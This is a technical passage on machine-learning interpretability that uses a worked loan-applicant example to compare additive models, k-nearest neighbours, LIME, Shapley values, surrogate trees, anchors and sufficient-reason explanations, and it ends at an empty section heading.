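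The two studies support the claim about accuracy mainly for modern additive models. Neither gives much reason to think that a shallow tree or k-NN usually comes close to the best black box when the label is a number. The choice of simple model also matters in credit scoring. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) says that lenders face a trade-off because random forests and boosted trees predict better than logistic regression. Rudin could accept this and still recommend an additive model with curves.

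Billa and colleagues tested no black boxes, so their results cannot show what interpretable models give up against the newest competitors. These include tabular foundation models, large networks that are pretrained on many tables and can then predict labels for a new table from its labelled rows. Rudin wrote in 2025 that very complex neural networks had made no impact on problems with noisy outcomes, and could not. Tabular foundation models directly challenge that prediction. They may also help additive models catch up. As its title indicates, *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to choose an additive model's interaction terms.

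In the 2018 paper, Rudin proposes a rule that would avoid the need for a general answer. For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody could deploy a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Either rule would make whoever wants to use the black box responsible for the testing.

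### Many accurate models, many explanations

In several of the earlier examples, many different models have nearly the same accuracy. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best.

Rudin uses the Rashomon effect, in which many different models are about equally accurate on the same data, to explain why accurate simple models exist. In noisy data, cases with identical features can have different outcomes. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another, so complicated models generalise worse and analysts have to use simpler ones. It also increases the share of possible models that have about the same accuracy. A large set of good models should contain whole neighbourhoods of similar functions. Some of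 these neighbourhoods will probably include a simple function, because simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely. For example, a smoother polynomial of lower degree may closely approximate a complicated one.

This reasoning applies only when outcomes are noisy and a simple family of models can approximate the complicated one. Photographs usually fail the first condition, because a picture of a chair always has the same correct label. Rudin thinks this is why complex networks dominate computer vision. Even when both conditions hold, an accurate simple model is likely but not guaranteed to exist, and a function that is simple for a mathematician may still be hard for a loan officer to read.

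The lender's eight records show both consequences of a large Rashomon set. If the lender tolerates one error, a single question about income is enough, but models that use only this question can disagree about Q. Q gets the loan if the cut-off is 32.5 but not if it is 47.5.

Breiman warned that two statisticians could fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the standard tests, and draw different conclusions about how the world works. This happened in Chang and colleagues' experiments on COMPAS data, where equally accurate additive models showed different effects of race and length of stay. Rudin agrees that one well-fitting model cannot reveal how the data came about. To learn about that process, Rudin's group fits many good models to resampled data and studies how important each feature is across all of them.

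Rudin, however, sees the same variety as an advantage for prediction, because if many trees are equally accurate, an expert can pick the one that is easiest to read or add requirements without losing accuracy. In the 2018 paper, Rudin counts the instability of decision trees as a strength for this reason, while acknowledging that other researchers disagree. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) takes a similar view of additive models. It examines how to find the model that best suits a particular user among those with similar accuracy but different-looking curves.

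A doctor choosing among several equally accurate models can pick the most readable one, which is easier to check. But a lender could use the same freedom to pick the model whose explanations are least embarrassing, such as one in which the effect of race has moved into correlated features. That model's explanations would still be faithful. If the lender uses the cut-off at 47.5, Q can learn from the explanation exactly why the model refused the loan, but not that an equally accurate and equally simple model would have granted it.

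## Why k-nearest neighbours counts as interpretable only loosely

k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) appears on most lists of interpretable models because a person can look at the neighbours. Barceló and colleagues call this view overly simplistic. We can combine their objection with Molnar's remarks on k-NN into an argument with four premises:

1. Plain k-NN learns no parameters, so the model has no parts to read.
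2. It learns no global structure, so each explanation covers one case, whereas one path of a tree covers many.
3. A neighbour explains a prediction only if a person can read the whole case, which fails when cases have hundreds of features.
4. The neighbours don't show which features made them similar, because the distance measure does that work unseen.

Molnar makes the first three points, except the comparison with trees, and accepts that neighbours can explain a prediction well when each case has few features. The fourth point develops a complaint from Barceló and colleagues that nobody can tell how much each feature matters when there are hundreds or thousands of them.

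### Parts and global structure

Plain k-NN has parts, though it learns none of them: the stored records, the number k, the vote, and each feature's weight in the distance. The lender's second distance measure, for example, counts one late payment as much as ten thousand of income, which is easy to understand. Billa and colleagues rely on this when they argue that the distance measure shows each feature's influence. But a weight shows only how much a difference in a feature matters, while a shape function also shows whether that difference raises or lowers the prediction. The weight on late payments could be the same in a town where late payers repaid more often than everyone else.

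Global structure is a harder question. The records, k and the distance measure specify the whole model, but a reader also needs some kind of overview. With only two features, we can calculate one. For k = 3, the lender's model predicts repayment when income (in thousands) is above these cut-offs:

| Late payments | Cut-off, raw units | Cut-off, one late payment = ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
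| 1 | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 40.1 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 40.1 | 51.9 |

This is an exact global explanation (up to rounding) for applicants with up to three late payments. In raw units, late payments make almost no difference to anyone. Under the second measure, each late payment raises the income an applicant needs. Q has one late payment and an income of 42, which is above the first cut-off for such applicants and below the second.

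k-NN can have a simple global pattern, but someone has to work it out because it can't be read directly from the records. With 20 features, the pattern would not fit in a printed table, whereas an additive model would still have 20 graphs.

A single list of neighbours can also explain more than one case. In raw units, D, E and F are the neighbours of Q and of every other applicant with one late payment and an income between about 40.0 and 47.5. This range doesn't appear in the list of neighbours, whereas a path in a tree consists entirely of such ranges. Each list also covers a narrower range than a path does. Applicants with one late payment fall under six different lists of neighbours, but only two paths in the tree that splits income at 32.5. Adding records usually narrows the ranges for the lists further.

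### Reading whole cases

Suppose a bank records 500 features for each applicant and uses k = 3. To compare an applicant with the three neighbours, a person would have to read 2,000 values, in no order of importance. Pictures are easier to compare, but rows in a bank's database become difficult to compare after a handful of columns.

Trees and additive models also become unreadable as they grow. Barceló and colleagues say that decision trees face similar challenges. In its table, the ICO rates trees as highly interpretable if they are "manageably small", linear regression as less interpretable with more features, and k-NN's explanations as more convincing when there are few features. The 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes the same decline for all three families, from simulatable to decomposable to merely algorithmically transparent. It says that a person can't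 simulate a k-NN model if k is very high, and can't understand its parts if the features or distance function are complicated.

As the number of features grows, k-NN loses interpretability faster than additive models and decision trees do. Explaining a prediction from a tree of depth five takes at most five features, even if the tree was trained on 500. With a 500-term additive model, a reader can at least sort the contributions by size. Plain k-NN uses all 500 features in every distance and doesn't rank them.

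The other two models are also easier to keep small. The training algorithm for a tree or an additive model can penalise extra leaves or terms, but plain k-NN has no training step that could drop a feature, so someone has to choose the features beforehand. The lender could train on ten times as many applicants and still get a tree with three leaves, whereas k-NN would store every applicant's record.

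### Publishing the distance measure

The complaint that the distance measure is unseen is partly about presentation, because the lender could publish it. Under the second measure, Q's neighbours are E, C and D. The lender could show how much each feature adds to the squared distance, and include the next applicant on the list:

| Applicant | Outcome | From income | From late payments | Squared distance |
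|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | default | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| C | default | 144 | 0 | 144 |
| D | repaid | 49 | 100 | 149 |
| F (not counted) | repaid | 64 | 100 | 164 |

Q can now see that C counts as closer than D only because C, like Q, has one late payment, and that F narrowly missed being a neighbour. A third feature would add one more column, so most of the critique does not apply to k-NN with three meaningful features and a published distance measure, though a reader still has no overview of the model. Guidotti and colleagues give a similar table for a Covid prediction, listing the lung capacity, CO level, class and distance of five neighbours, but it does not show how much each of the two features contributes to each distance.

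Publishing the measure doesn't justify it, and Q could reasonably ask why one late payment should count as much as ten thousand of income. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) suggests that the neighbours can help developers answer such questions. Developers can check which neighbours led to a wrong prediction, and often get clues about how to choose better features or a better distance measure.

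We can try this on the lender's records by predicting each past applicant's outcome from the three nearest others. In raw units, the model gets D and E wrong. D repaid and had no late payments, but D's neighbours are B, C and E, who had three, one and two. E defaulted after two late payments, but the two applicants nearest to E are D and F, who had none. From these errors, we might reasonably conclude that late payments should count for more. But when we count each late payment as ten thousand of income, the model still gets D and E wrong, and gets A wrong too. Also, only someone with many cases whose outcomes are known can run this kind of check, and a refused applicant does not have them.

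### Is k-NN simulatable?

Some researchers put k-NN in the strongest category of interpretable models. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) requires an interpretable function to be both simulatable and decomposable, in Lipton's terms. Its examples are sparse linear models, small decision trees, short rule lists and nearest neighbours, the only one listed without a limit on its size. A 2021 engineering survey, also called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, says that k-NN is easy to simulate because its variables and similarity measures are fairly intuitive.

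Whether this is right depends mostly on the number of records. To predict Q's outcome by hand, a person would calculate two differences for each of the eight records, square them and add them up, which takes 40 operations, and then take a vote among the three closest records. With a million records and 20 features, the distance calculations would take 59 million operations, or nearly two years at one per second without a break. An additive model with 20 features would need 20 lookups and a sum.

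If a program supplies the three nearest neighbours, a person can check the vote in seconds. But to check that no other record is closer, they would have to go through every record. People who call k-NN simulatable probably have only the vote in mind.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), like Billa and colleagues, makes the more modest claim that k-NN is algorithmically transparent. This is true for any number of records, but a clear procedure can still use a distance measure that nobody understands.

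### Attributing the prediction to features

Calculating how much each feature contributed to a prediction can improve k-NN's explanations without changing the model. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) does this by rewriting k-NN as a small neural network that makes the same predictions.

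Their method uses the fact that a majority vote comes down to a comparison between two cases. With k = 3, the model predicts repayment if the second-closest applicant who repaid is closer than the second-closest who defaulted. For Q, these are F and C under both distance measures. We can subtract F's squared distance from C's, one feature at a time. A positive result favours repayment:

| Distance measure | Income | Late payments | Total | Prediction |
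|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 144 − 64 = +80 | 0 − 1 = −1 | +79 | repaid |
| One late payment = ten thousand | 144 − 64 = +80 | 0 − 100 = −100 | −20 | default |

The list of neighbours did not show that Q's late payment hardly mattered under the first measure but decided the outcome under the second.

The table shows the method in its simplest form. Bley and colleagues recommend averaging over several pairs of cases and shifting the reference point for the comparison. With these settings, the contributions no longer have to add up to the total. The method takes only about as much computation as two ordinary predictions.

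Bley and colleagues tested their method for finding the features that matter most to a k-NN prediction by removing features from each case in order of estimated importance and recording how soon the prediction changed. Their method did better than two general methods, Occlusion and SHAP, on 9 of 11 datasets. The advantage was large for medical images but tiny for some tabular datasets. SHAP estimates Shapley values by removing features in random orders. The experiment used only ten orders per case, so SHAP might have done better with more computation. The test measures whether the attributions are faithful, which doesn't guarantee that people understand them.

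*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) says that k-NN still lacks a proper measure of feature importance, and proposes one that compares the nearest cases from each class. Like the method of Bley and colleagues, this measure can use cases that had no vote in the prediction. For example, F is not one of Q's three nearest neighbours under the second distance measure, but the attribution still depends on F. The method produces a sum of contributions, so a reader who wants precedents still needs the list of neighbours.

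### Keeping a few prototypes

Another fix is to keep a small set of representative cases, or prototypes, and compare new applicants only with those. The ICO's table describes prototype methods as interpretable by design.

Suppose the lender keeps only C, who defaulted, and F, who repaid, and gives each new applicant the outcome of the closer one. In raw units, this changes no predictions for anyone with up to three late payments. Under the second measure, the new model predicts repayment if:

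income > 37.5 + 5 × (number of late payments)

The cut-offs are now 37.5, 42.5, 47.5 and 52.5, which are close to those of the full model. An applicant with no late payments and an income of 36 would lose the loan, but the decision would change for few others.

The lender now has a global explanation that fits on one line. It is a linear model, and therefore an additive one. This always happens with two prototypes and Euclidean distance, because the points equally far from both lie on a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two features). More prototypes would allow a more complicated boundary but give people more to read.

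However, Q's explanation no longer includes E, who defaulted and is the past applicant most like Q. Someone also has to choose the prototypes, and a small set is unlikely to reproduce the full model so closely on a larger dataset.

### Learning what counts as similar

A program can also learn the distance measure from the data. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model called NN-kNN. For each stored case, the model learns how much each feature counts, how close a new case must be for the stored case to have any effect, and how strongly the stored case then votes.

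The paper's clearest result is on an artificial dataset with two features. The first feature determines the label when its value is below 100, and the second determines it otherwise. No single set of feature weights suits every case, and models limited to one set reached at most 76% accuracy. A model that combined four sets reached about 93%, compared with 67% for an ordinary neural network. It learned one set of weights that ignored the first feature and another that ignored the second. This version of k-NN therefore has learned parts that a reader can inspect, and they match how the data was generated.

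This works less well as an explanation when the features come from a neural network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, plain k-NN was right 34% of the time when it compared pixels. NN-kNN reached 69%, the same as an ordinary image network. But it compared images using 128 numbers computed by a network, and nobody can say what each number means. It also compared each new image with a sample of 500 stored images, so the explanation could depend on which images were in the sample.

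The neighbours can be puzzling as a result. For the film review "I loved looking at this movie", the most influential stored case was "I loved this film", which makes sense. The second most influential was a negative review with no obvious connection. Ye and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the test data stopped improving, which probably makes their figures a little too high. They have not yet formally evaluated how interpretable the model is.

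*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* applies the same idea to tables. It starts from TabICL, a tabular foundation model that converts each row into 512 numbers. The paper replaces the network's final layer with a weighted average of the training labels, and in one version the k nearest rows share the weight equally. On 55 datasets with yes-or-no labels, this version averaged 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a similar model with an ordinary final layer.

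The catch is the number of neighbours. The paper measures how widely the weights w are spread by their perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ)

Perplexity equals k when k cases have equal weights. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 2.8, a little less than three equal neighbours. When the researchers chose k for accuracy, the average perplexity was about 12% of the training rows, which would mean 1,200 neighbours in a table of 10,000. With k fixed at 5, a person could inspect all the neighbours, but accuracy fell to 81.3%. That drop may well be acceptable, since the paper also found that ordinary k-NN was about five percentage points less accurate with similarly few neighbours.

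The learned distances sometimes make medical sense. In a test on 154 patients with k = 5, the model predicted diabetes correctly for 75.3%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary k-NN. The neighbours it chose were more alike in glucose and body mass index, two of the main risk factors, and less alike in insulin and skin thickness. The paper says clinicians would need to investigate whether this reflects real causes.

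In plain k-NN, deleting a distant record never changes a prediction. A less visible drawback of the new model is that the 512 numbers for each row depend on the other training rows and their labels, so deleting one could change which rows are nearest. The weighted average is easy to check, but much of the computation happens before it. The paper still gives the new model and plain k-NN the same, highest level of interpretability because both use only distances. It classifies the learned part on a separate scale.

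### When k-NN is interpretable

Lipton's three senses of transparency place different demands on k-NN:

| Sense | What k-NN needs |
|---|---|
| Simulatability | Few enough records and features for a person to calculate every distance |
| Decomposability | Meaningful features and a published distance measure that adds up their differences |
| Algorithmic transparency | A distance measure fixed in advance, so that the classical guarantees apply |

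The lender's model meets all three conditions. A bank's model with a million records and three published features would not be simulatable, but the bank could still explain single predictions clearly if it kept k small. If the model used 500 features, even those explanations would be hard to read without prototypes or attributions.

Learned similarity also weakens algorithmic transparency, the sense of interpretability that k-NN otherwise meets most easily. Cover and Hart's guarantee applies to neighbours under a fixed distance measure and does not automatically extend to a measure learned from the same data. The paper on tabular foundation models explicitly makes no claim about how the models' predictions behave with unlimited data.

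## The three explanation styles applied to other models

Analysts often explain a model in a style that doesn't match its structure. Bley and colleagues, for example, wrote k-NN predictions as sums of contributions, although k-NN is not an additive model. *Methods Overview* names flexibility as the biggest strength of separating the explanation from the model, because an analyst can change the model and keep the same kind of explanation. But someone then has to construct the sum, conditions or set of cases, and the result may leave out or misdescribe part of what the model does.

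### Fitting a sum near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a small linear model to a complicated model's predictions around one input x:

1. Describe x by components that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many altered copies of x by removing some of the components, and record the complicated model's prediction f(z) for each copy z.
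3. Give each copy a weight that depends on its distance D from the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The number σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Choose at most K components and fit a linear model g that minimises the weighted squared error, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))². Here z′ lists which components are present in the copy (1) and which are absent (0).

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, it gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its accuracy alone did not reveal.

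The width of the neighbourhood can reverse the explanation. For example, the one-question model predicts repayment for incomes between 32.5 and 40 or above 47.5 (in thousands), so it refuses Q, whose income is 42. If we fit a straight line to its predictions for all incomes within 5 of Q's, the line slopes downwards, because only the lowest incomes in that range get a loan. A higher income then seems to hurt Q. If we include all incomes within 20 of Q's, the line slopes upwards, and a higher income seems to help.

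Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits the model and showing the result to the user. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured this fit for neural networks of increasing complexity. Linear explanations quickly became unfaithful as the networks grew, and ordinary decision trees no longer fit well once the networks had two or three layers.

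### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₘz′ₘ

Each z′ is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and each φ is the amount credited to that feature. Lundberg and Lee set three requirements for these amounts. They must add up to the model's prediction, an absent feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every context. Only one set of amounts meets all three requirements, the Shapley values from game theory:

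φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The value v(S) is the average prediction when we know only the features in S. This is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in the prediction when feature i is revealed. LIME's usual settings don't produce these values. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, estimates them, and one version does so by changing the weights in LIME's regression.

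We can calculate the Shapley values for Q's score in the lender's additive model. When a feature is unknown, we average over its values in the eight past records:

| Known features | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.4375 |
| Income | 1.0625 |
| Late payments | 0 |
| Both | 1.5 |

Revealing Q's income raises the average by 1.5, whether we do it first (from −0.4375 to 1.0625) or second (from 0 to 1.5). Revealing the late payment adds 0.4375 in either order. Q's explanation is therefore a baseline of −0.4375, plus 1.5 for income and 0.4375 for late payments, which gives the score of 1.5. These are the same contributions we got earlier by centring the shape functions.

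This is true of every additive model with independent features. When we reveal feature i, the terms for all the other features stay the same, so for every set S:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ

The weights in the Shapley formula add up to 1, so φᵢ is also the contribution minus its average.

Independence matters because otherwise one feature carries information about another. If we average only over past applicants who match Q on the known feature (an income above 32.5 or exactly one late payment), instead of over all eight records, Q's values change to about 1.49 and 0.45. They change because applicants with higher incomes had slightly better payment records on average. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that filling in unknown features from all the records recovers an additive model's centred contributions even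 when the features are dependent.

### What a sum cannot show about interactions

If a model isn't additive, its Shapley values still add up to the prediction, but very different models can have the same values. Compare two models of the chance that a patient recovers:

| Drugs taken | Drugs cancel out | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
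| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose all four combinations of the two drugs are equally common. For a patient who takes only the first drug, both models get the same explanation, a baseline of 0.5 plus 0.25 for taking the first drug and 0.25 for not taking the second. The patient can't tell from this explanation whether also taking the second drug would reduce the chance of recovery to 0.5 or to 0.

Any model can be written as a sum of one-feature terms, pairwise terms, three-way terms and so on. Bordt and von Luxburg show that a feature's Shapley value is its own term, plus half of each pairwise term that includes it, a third of each three-way term that includes it, and so on. A feature can therefore get a value of zero while taking part in several interactions that cancel out. Bordt and von Luxburg propose longer explanations that separately list interactions of up to a chosen number of features.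 Explanations that include pairs recover a GA²M exactly, but people have more terms to read.

Bordt and von Luxburg also measured how much interaction several kinds of model contained on four datasets. The k-NN models contained a great deal, although they tended to be less accurate than the additive ones. A sum is a poor way to explain k-NN, but Bordt and von Luxburg don't conclude that k-NN is hard to explain, since one can simply show the k cases.

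*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) supplements the sum by comparing a feature's effect on its own with its effect in the context of the other features. In the model where the drugs cancel out, knowing only that the patient takes the first drug leaves the expected recovery at 0.5. If we already know that the patient isn't taking the second drug, learning that they take the first raises the expected recovery from 0.5 to 1. In the additive model, the effect is 0.25 in both cases. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of these two effects, so it is 0.25 in both models.

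Oh uses such comparisons to label each feature, for example as acting alone, amplified by the others or made redundant by them. On eight real datasets, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels. The share depends on the threshold for counting an effect as relevant, but similar SHAP values are still poor evidence that two features work in the same way.

### Surrogate trees

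To explain a model by conditions, an analyst can train a decision tree, called a surrogate tree, on the model's predictions instead of the real outcomes. An early example is Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, which extracts trees from neural networks. Ordinary trees run short of training cases near the leaves, but the program that trains a surrogate can generate as many cases as it needs and use the network to label them.

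Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the share of test cases on which the tree and the network agree. It ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% on four datasets, with trees of at most 15 questions (some combining several conditions). These trees also predicted the real outcomes better than trees trained directly on the data. Still, at 85.7% fidelity, the tree's path for one case in seven leads to a prediction the network did not make. Craven and Shavlik suggested using their method on other "opaque" systems, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

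Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) argue in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* that a surrogate tree mirrors the original model's computation as long as it approximates the model well. One of their own results makes this hard to believe, because the trees they extracted from a single model differed too much to all mirror the same computation. They extracted ten trees from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk and compared the questions at matching positions. On average, only 52% were identical when the program sampled 2,000 cases for each question, and 67% when it sampled 20,000.

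High fidelity can also hide a loss of accuracy. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did. It had apparently missed some of what made the network useful.

A surrogate can be exact for some models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts a random forest or a boosted model into the smallest single tree that makes the same prediction for every input. That tree may still be too large to read.

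### Anchors

An anchor is a short rule that explains one prediction and doesn't require a whole tree. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define it as a set of conditions that the input meets and that almost always lead to the same prediction, even when the other features change. They judge a rule A by two quantities:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A)

coverage(A) = P(z meets A)

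Here x is the input to explain and z is a randomly altered input. A rule is an anchor if its precision meets a threshold, usually 95% in the paper. The program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, estimating precision by sampling. It keeps several candidates at each step and returns the anchor with the highest coverage among those it finds.

For Q and the lender's additive model, we can calculate both quantities exactly. To find the precision of a rule about income, for instance, we keep Q's income and take the late payments from each past applicant in turn:

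| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Income above 32.5 | 75% | 62.5% |
| Fewer than two late payments | 62.5% | 75% |
| Both conditions | 100% | 50% |

Only the combined rule is an anchor at the 95% threshold. It is also Q's path in the tree that splits income at 32.5. At a 70% threshold, the income condition alone would be an anchor, even though E meets it and the model refuses E. An anchor is therefore weaker than a sufficient reason, which allows no exceptions.

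One of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples is a model of 400 boosted trees that predicts whether loans on the Lending Club website will go bad. A credit score of 649 or less was an anchor for a bad loan. An anchor for a good loan combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

Many anchors apply to few people. Their average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6% of the test cases across three datasets and three kinds of model. Anchors for predictions close to the decision boundary can be especially long. One had nine conditions, for a person whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same case, though Ribeiro and colleagues think this is unlikely. The paths of a single tree never conflict, because each case reaches exactly one leaf.

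### Neighbours inside a neural network

Each layer of a neural network represents the input as a list of numbers. An analyst can explain a prediction by showing the training cases whose numbers in a chosen layer are most similar to those of the new case. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) tested which layer works best by measuring how often the label of the nearest training image matched the network's prediction. The test used 1,000 test images from each of two datasets.

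Agreement rose from 96.2% in the first layer to 99.8% in the last on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 32.8% to 88.1% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Yadav and Chaudhuri therefore used the last layer for their other experiments. But a well-trained network tends to put images of the same class close together in its last layer, so many other nearby images probably had the same label. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the nearest image played any special part in the prediction.

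Influence functions select training cases by their effect on the model instead of their similarity to the case being explained. Plumb and colleagues explain that these functions measure how a prediction would change if one training case counted infinitesimally more. A simple example is a model that predicts the average training label for everyone. Giving case i a little extra weight moves the average towards its label yᵢ, at a rate of yᵢ minus the current average. If nine of ten applicants repaid (label 1) and one defaulted (label 0), the influence is +0.1 for each repayment and −0.9 for the default. The least typical case therefore has the most influence, even on predictions for applicants unlike it. Yadav and Chaudhuri note that influence functions tend to return outliers.

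The original theory requires a smooth model and a convex training problem, so that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition, but Plumb and colleagues report that later work relaxed these assumptions.

### Removing the neighbours

In k-NN, we can calculate what happens if we delete the cases that explain a prediction. Without E, D and F, Q's nearest neighbours in raw units would be C, B and G, and the prediction would change from repayment to default. Yadav and Chaudhuri tried something similar with neural networks. For each of 500 test images, they removed the k nearest training images, retrained the network and checked whether its prediction changed. For 100 test images, they did the same with the k most influential training images.

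| Predictions changed after removing | 1 image | 5 images | 10 images | 15 images | 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nearest | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MNIST, most influential | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, nearest | 21.2% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, most influential | 23% | 19% | 22% | 19% | 21% |

Removing 20 images changed predictions about as often as removing one. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information for the network to learn from. That could explain the low figures for MNIST, but it is hard to see why removing a single photograph would change a fifth of the predictions on CIFAR-10.

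Retraining is a more likely cause. Training usually involves some randomness, so two networks trained on the same data can disagree about difficult images. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control run in which they retrained the network on the full training set, so we can't tell how many predictions would have changed anyway. For every value of k, the network's average loss (a measure of its error) on the CIFAR-10 test images fell after they removed the neighbours. We would expect it to rise if the neighbours had been supporting the correct predictions.

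The comparison with influence functions is also weak, because Yadav and Chaudhuri saved computation by looking for influential images in a sample of only 1,000. The experiment gives little reason to think that either kind of case explains why a network made its prediction.

### Computing a prediction and imitating the computation

Some models other than k-NN also compute their predictions from cases. Plumb and colleagues write a random forest's prediction as a weighted average of the training labels, the same formula that describes k-NN. Each tree divides its weight equally among the training cases in the new case's leaf, and the forest averages these weights over its trees. If the lender averaged the predictions of the 32.5 and 47.5 trees, D, F, G and H would each have a weight of 1/8 in Q's prediction, and B, C and E would each have a weight of 1/6. This explanation is exact, but it includes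 seven of the eight past applicants, and the explanation for a large forest could easily include thousands of cases.

Prototype networks are neural networks that compare inputs with example cases. *Methods Overview* mentions ProtoViT, which classifies an image by a weighted sum over prototypes from the training data. These prototypes are part of the calculation, unlike neighbours that an analyst looks up afterwards. But the network learns what counts as similar, so a reader may see which prototype mattered without knowing why it matched.

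A surrogate only has to give the same predictions as the original model. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls this external fidelity and notes that it does not guarantee a similar decision process. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of representing a random forest by a simpler model, using 11 simulations and 67 real datasets. They measured how closely each simpler model matched the forest's predictions and its use of the features.

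In simulations with linear effects, a linear surrogate matched the forest's predictions well but used the features quite differently. On the real datasets, the most typical tree from the forest came closest to the forest's use of features, but it matched the predictions comparatively poorly when the labels were numbers. Even similar use of features is only rough evidence that two models perform the same computation.

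A surrogate can have perfect external fidelity and still not show how the original model reached its score. The lender's 32.5 tree and additive model grant loans to the same applicants, so the tree is an exact surrogate for the additive model. B's path in the tree, "income of 32.5 or less", is also a sufficient reason for the additive model's refusal. But the additive model reached B's score of −5 by adding −3 for income and −2 for late payments. If the lender used the tree to explain that score, B would not learn that the late payments had lowered it.

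## How hard it is to compute feature-based explanations for each model

B's low income is a sufficient reason for the lender's refusal, because the model would refuse B however many late payments B had. An explanation like this names features of the case and doesn't depend on curves, paths or neighbours, so the same definition works for every model. Researchers have therefore compared models by how much computation these explanations take, and some treat the result as a measure of interpretability.

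### Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the prediction f(x) if:

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on the features in S

The set of all features always meets this condition, so the useful sufficient reasons are small ones. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature from it violates the condition, and minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer features.

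In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference between minimal and minimum sufficient reasons with a one-neighbour model that has three yes-or-no features. The model stores all eight possible cases, so every input takes the label of the stored case it matches. The cases (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) are positive and the other five are negative. For the negative input (0, 0, 0), {3} is a sufficient reason because every positive case has a 1 in third place. So is {1, 2}, because no positive case has a 0 in both of the first two places. Neither {1} nor {2} is enough alone, since (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) are positive. Both reasons are therefore minimal, but only {3} is minimum because it has fewer features.

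A program can find a minimal sufficient reason by starting with all the features and trying to remove each in turn. If it tries features 1 and 2 first, it removes both and ends with {3}. If it tries feature 3 first, it removes that feature but must keep the other two, and ends with {1, 2}. This takes one check per feature. Finding a minimum sufficient reason, one with the fewest features possible, may mean comparing many more sets, and 100 features have about 10³⁰ subsets.

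The most useful counterfactual explanation is usually the nearest input with a different prediction. "Nearest" can mean the fewest changed features or the shortest distance. For (0, 0, 0), changing the prediction requires changing feature 3 and at least one of features 1 and 2.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) use a general connection between the two kinds of explanation in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. A sufficient reason must block every way of changing the prediction, so it must contain at least one feature from each set of features that could be changed to alter the prediction. In the example, these sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and the only minimal sets that contain a feature from each are {3} and {1, 2}.

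### The models compared

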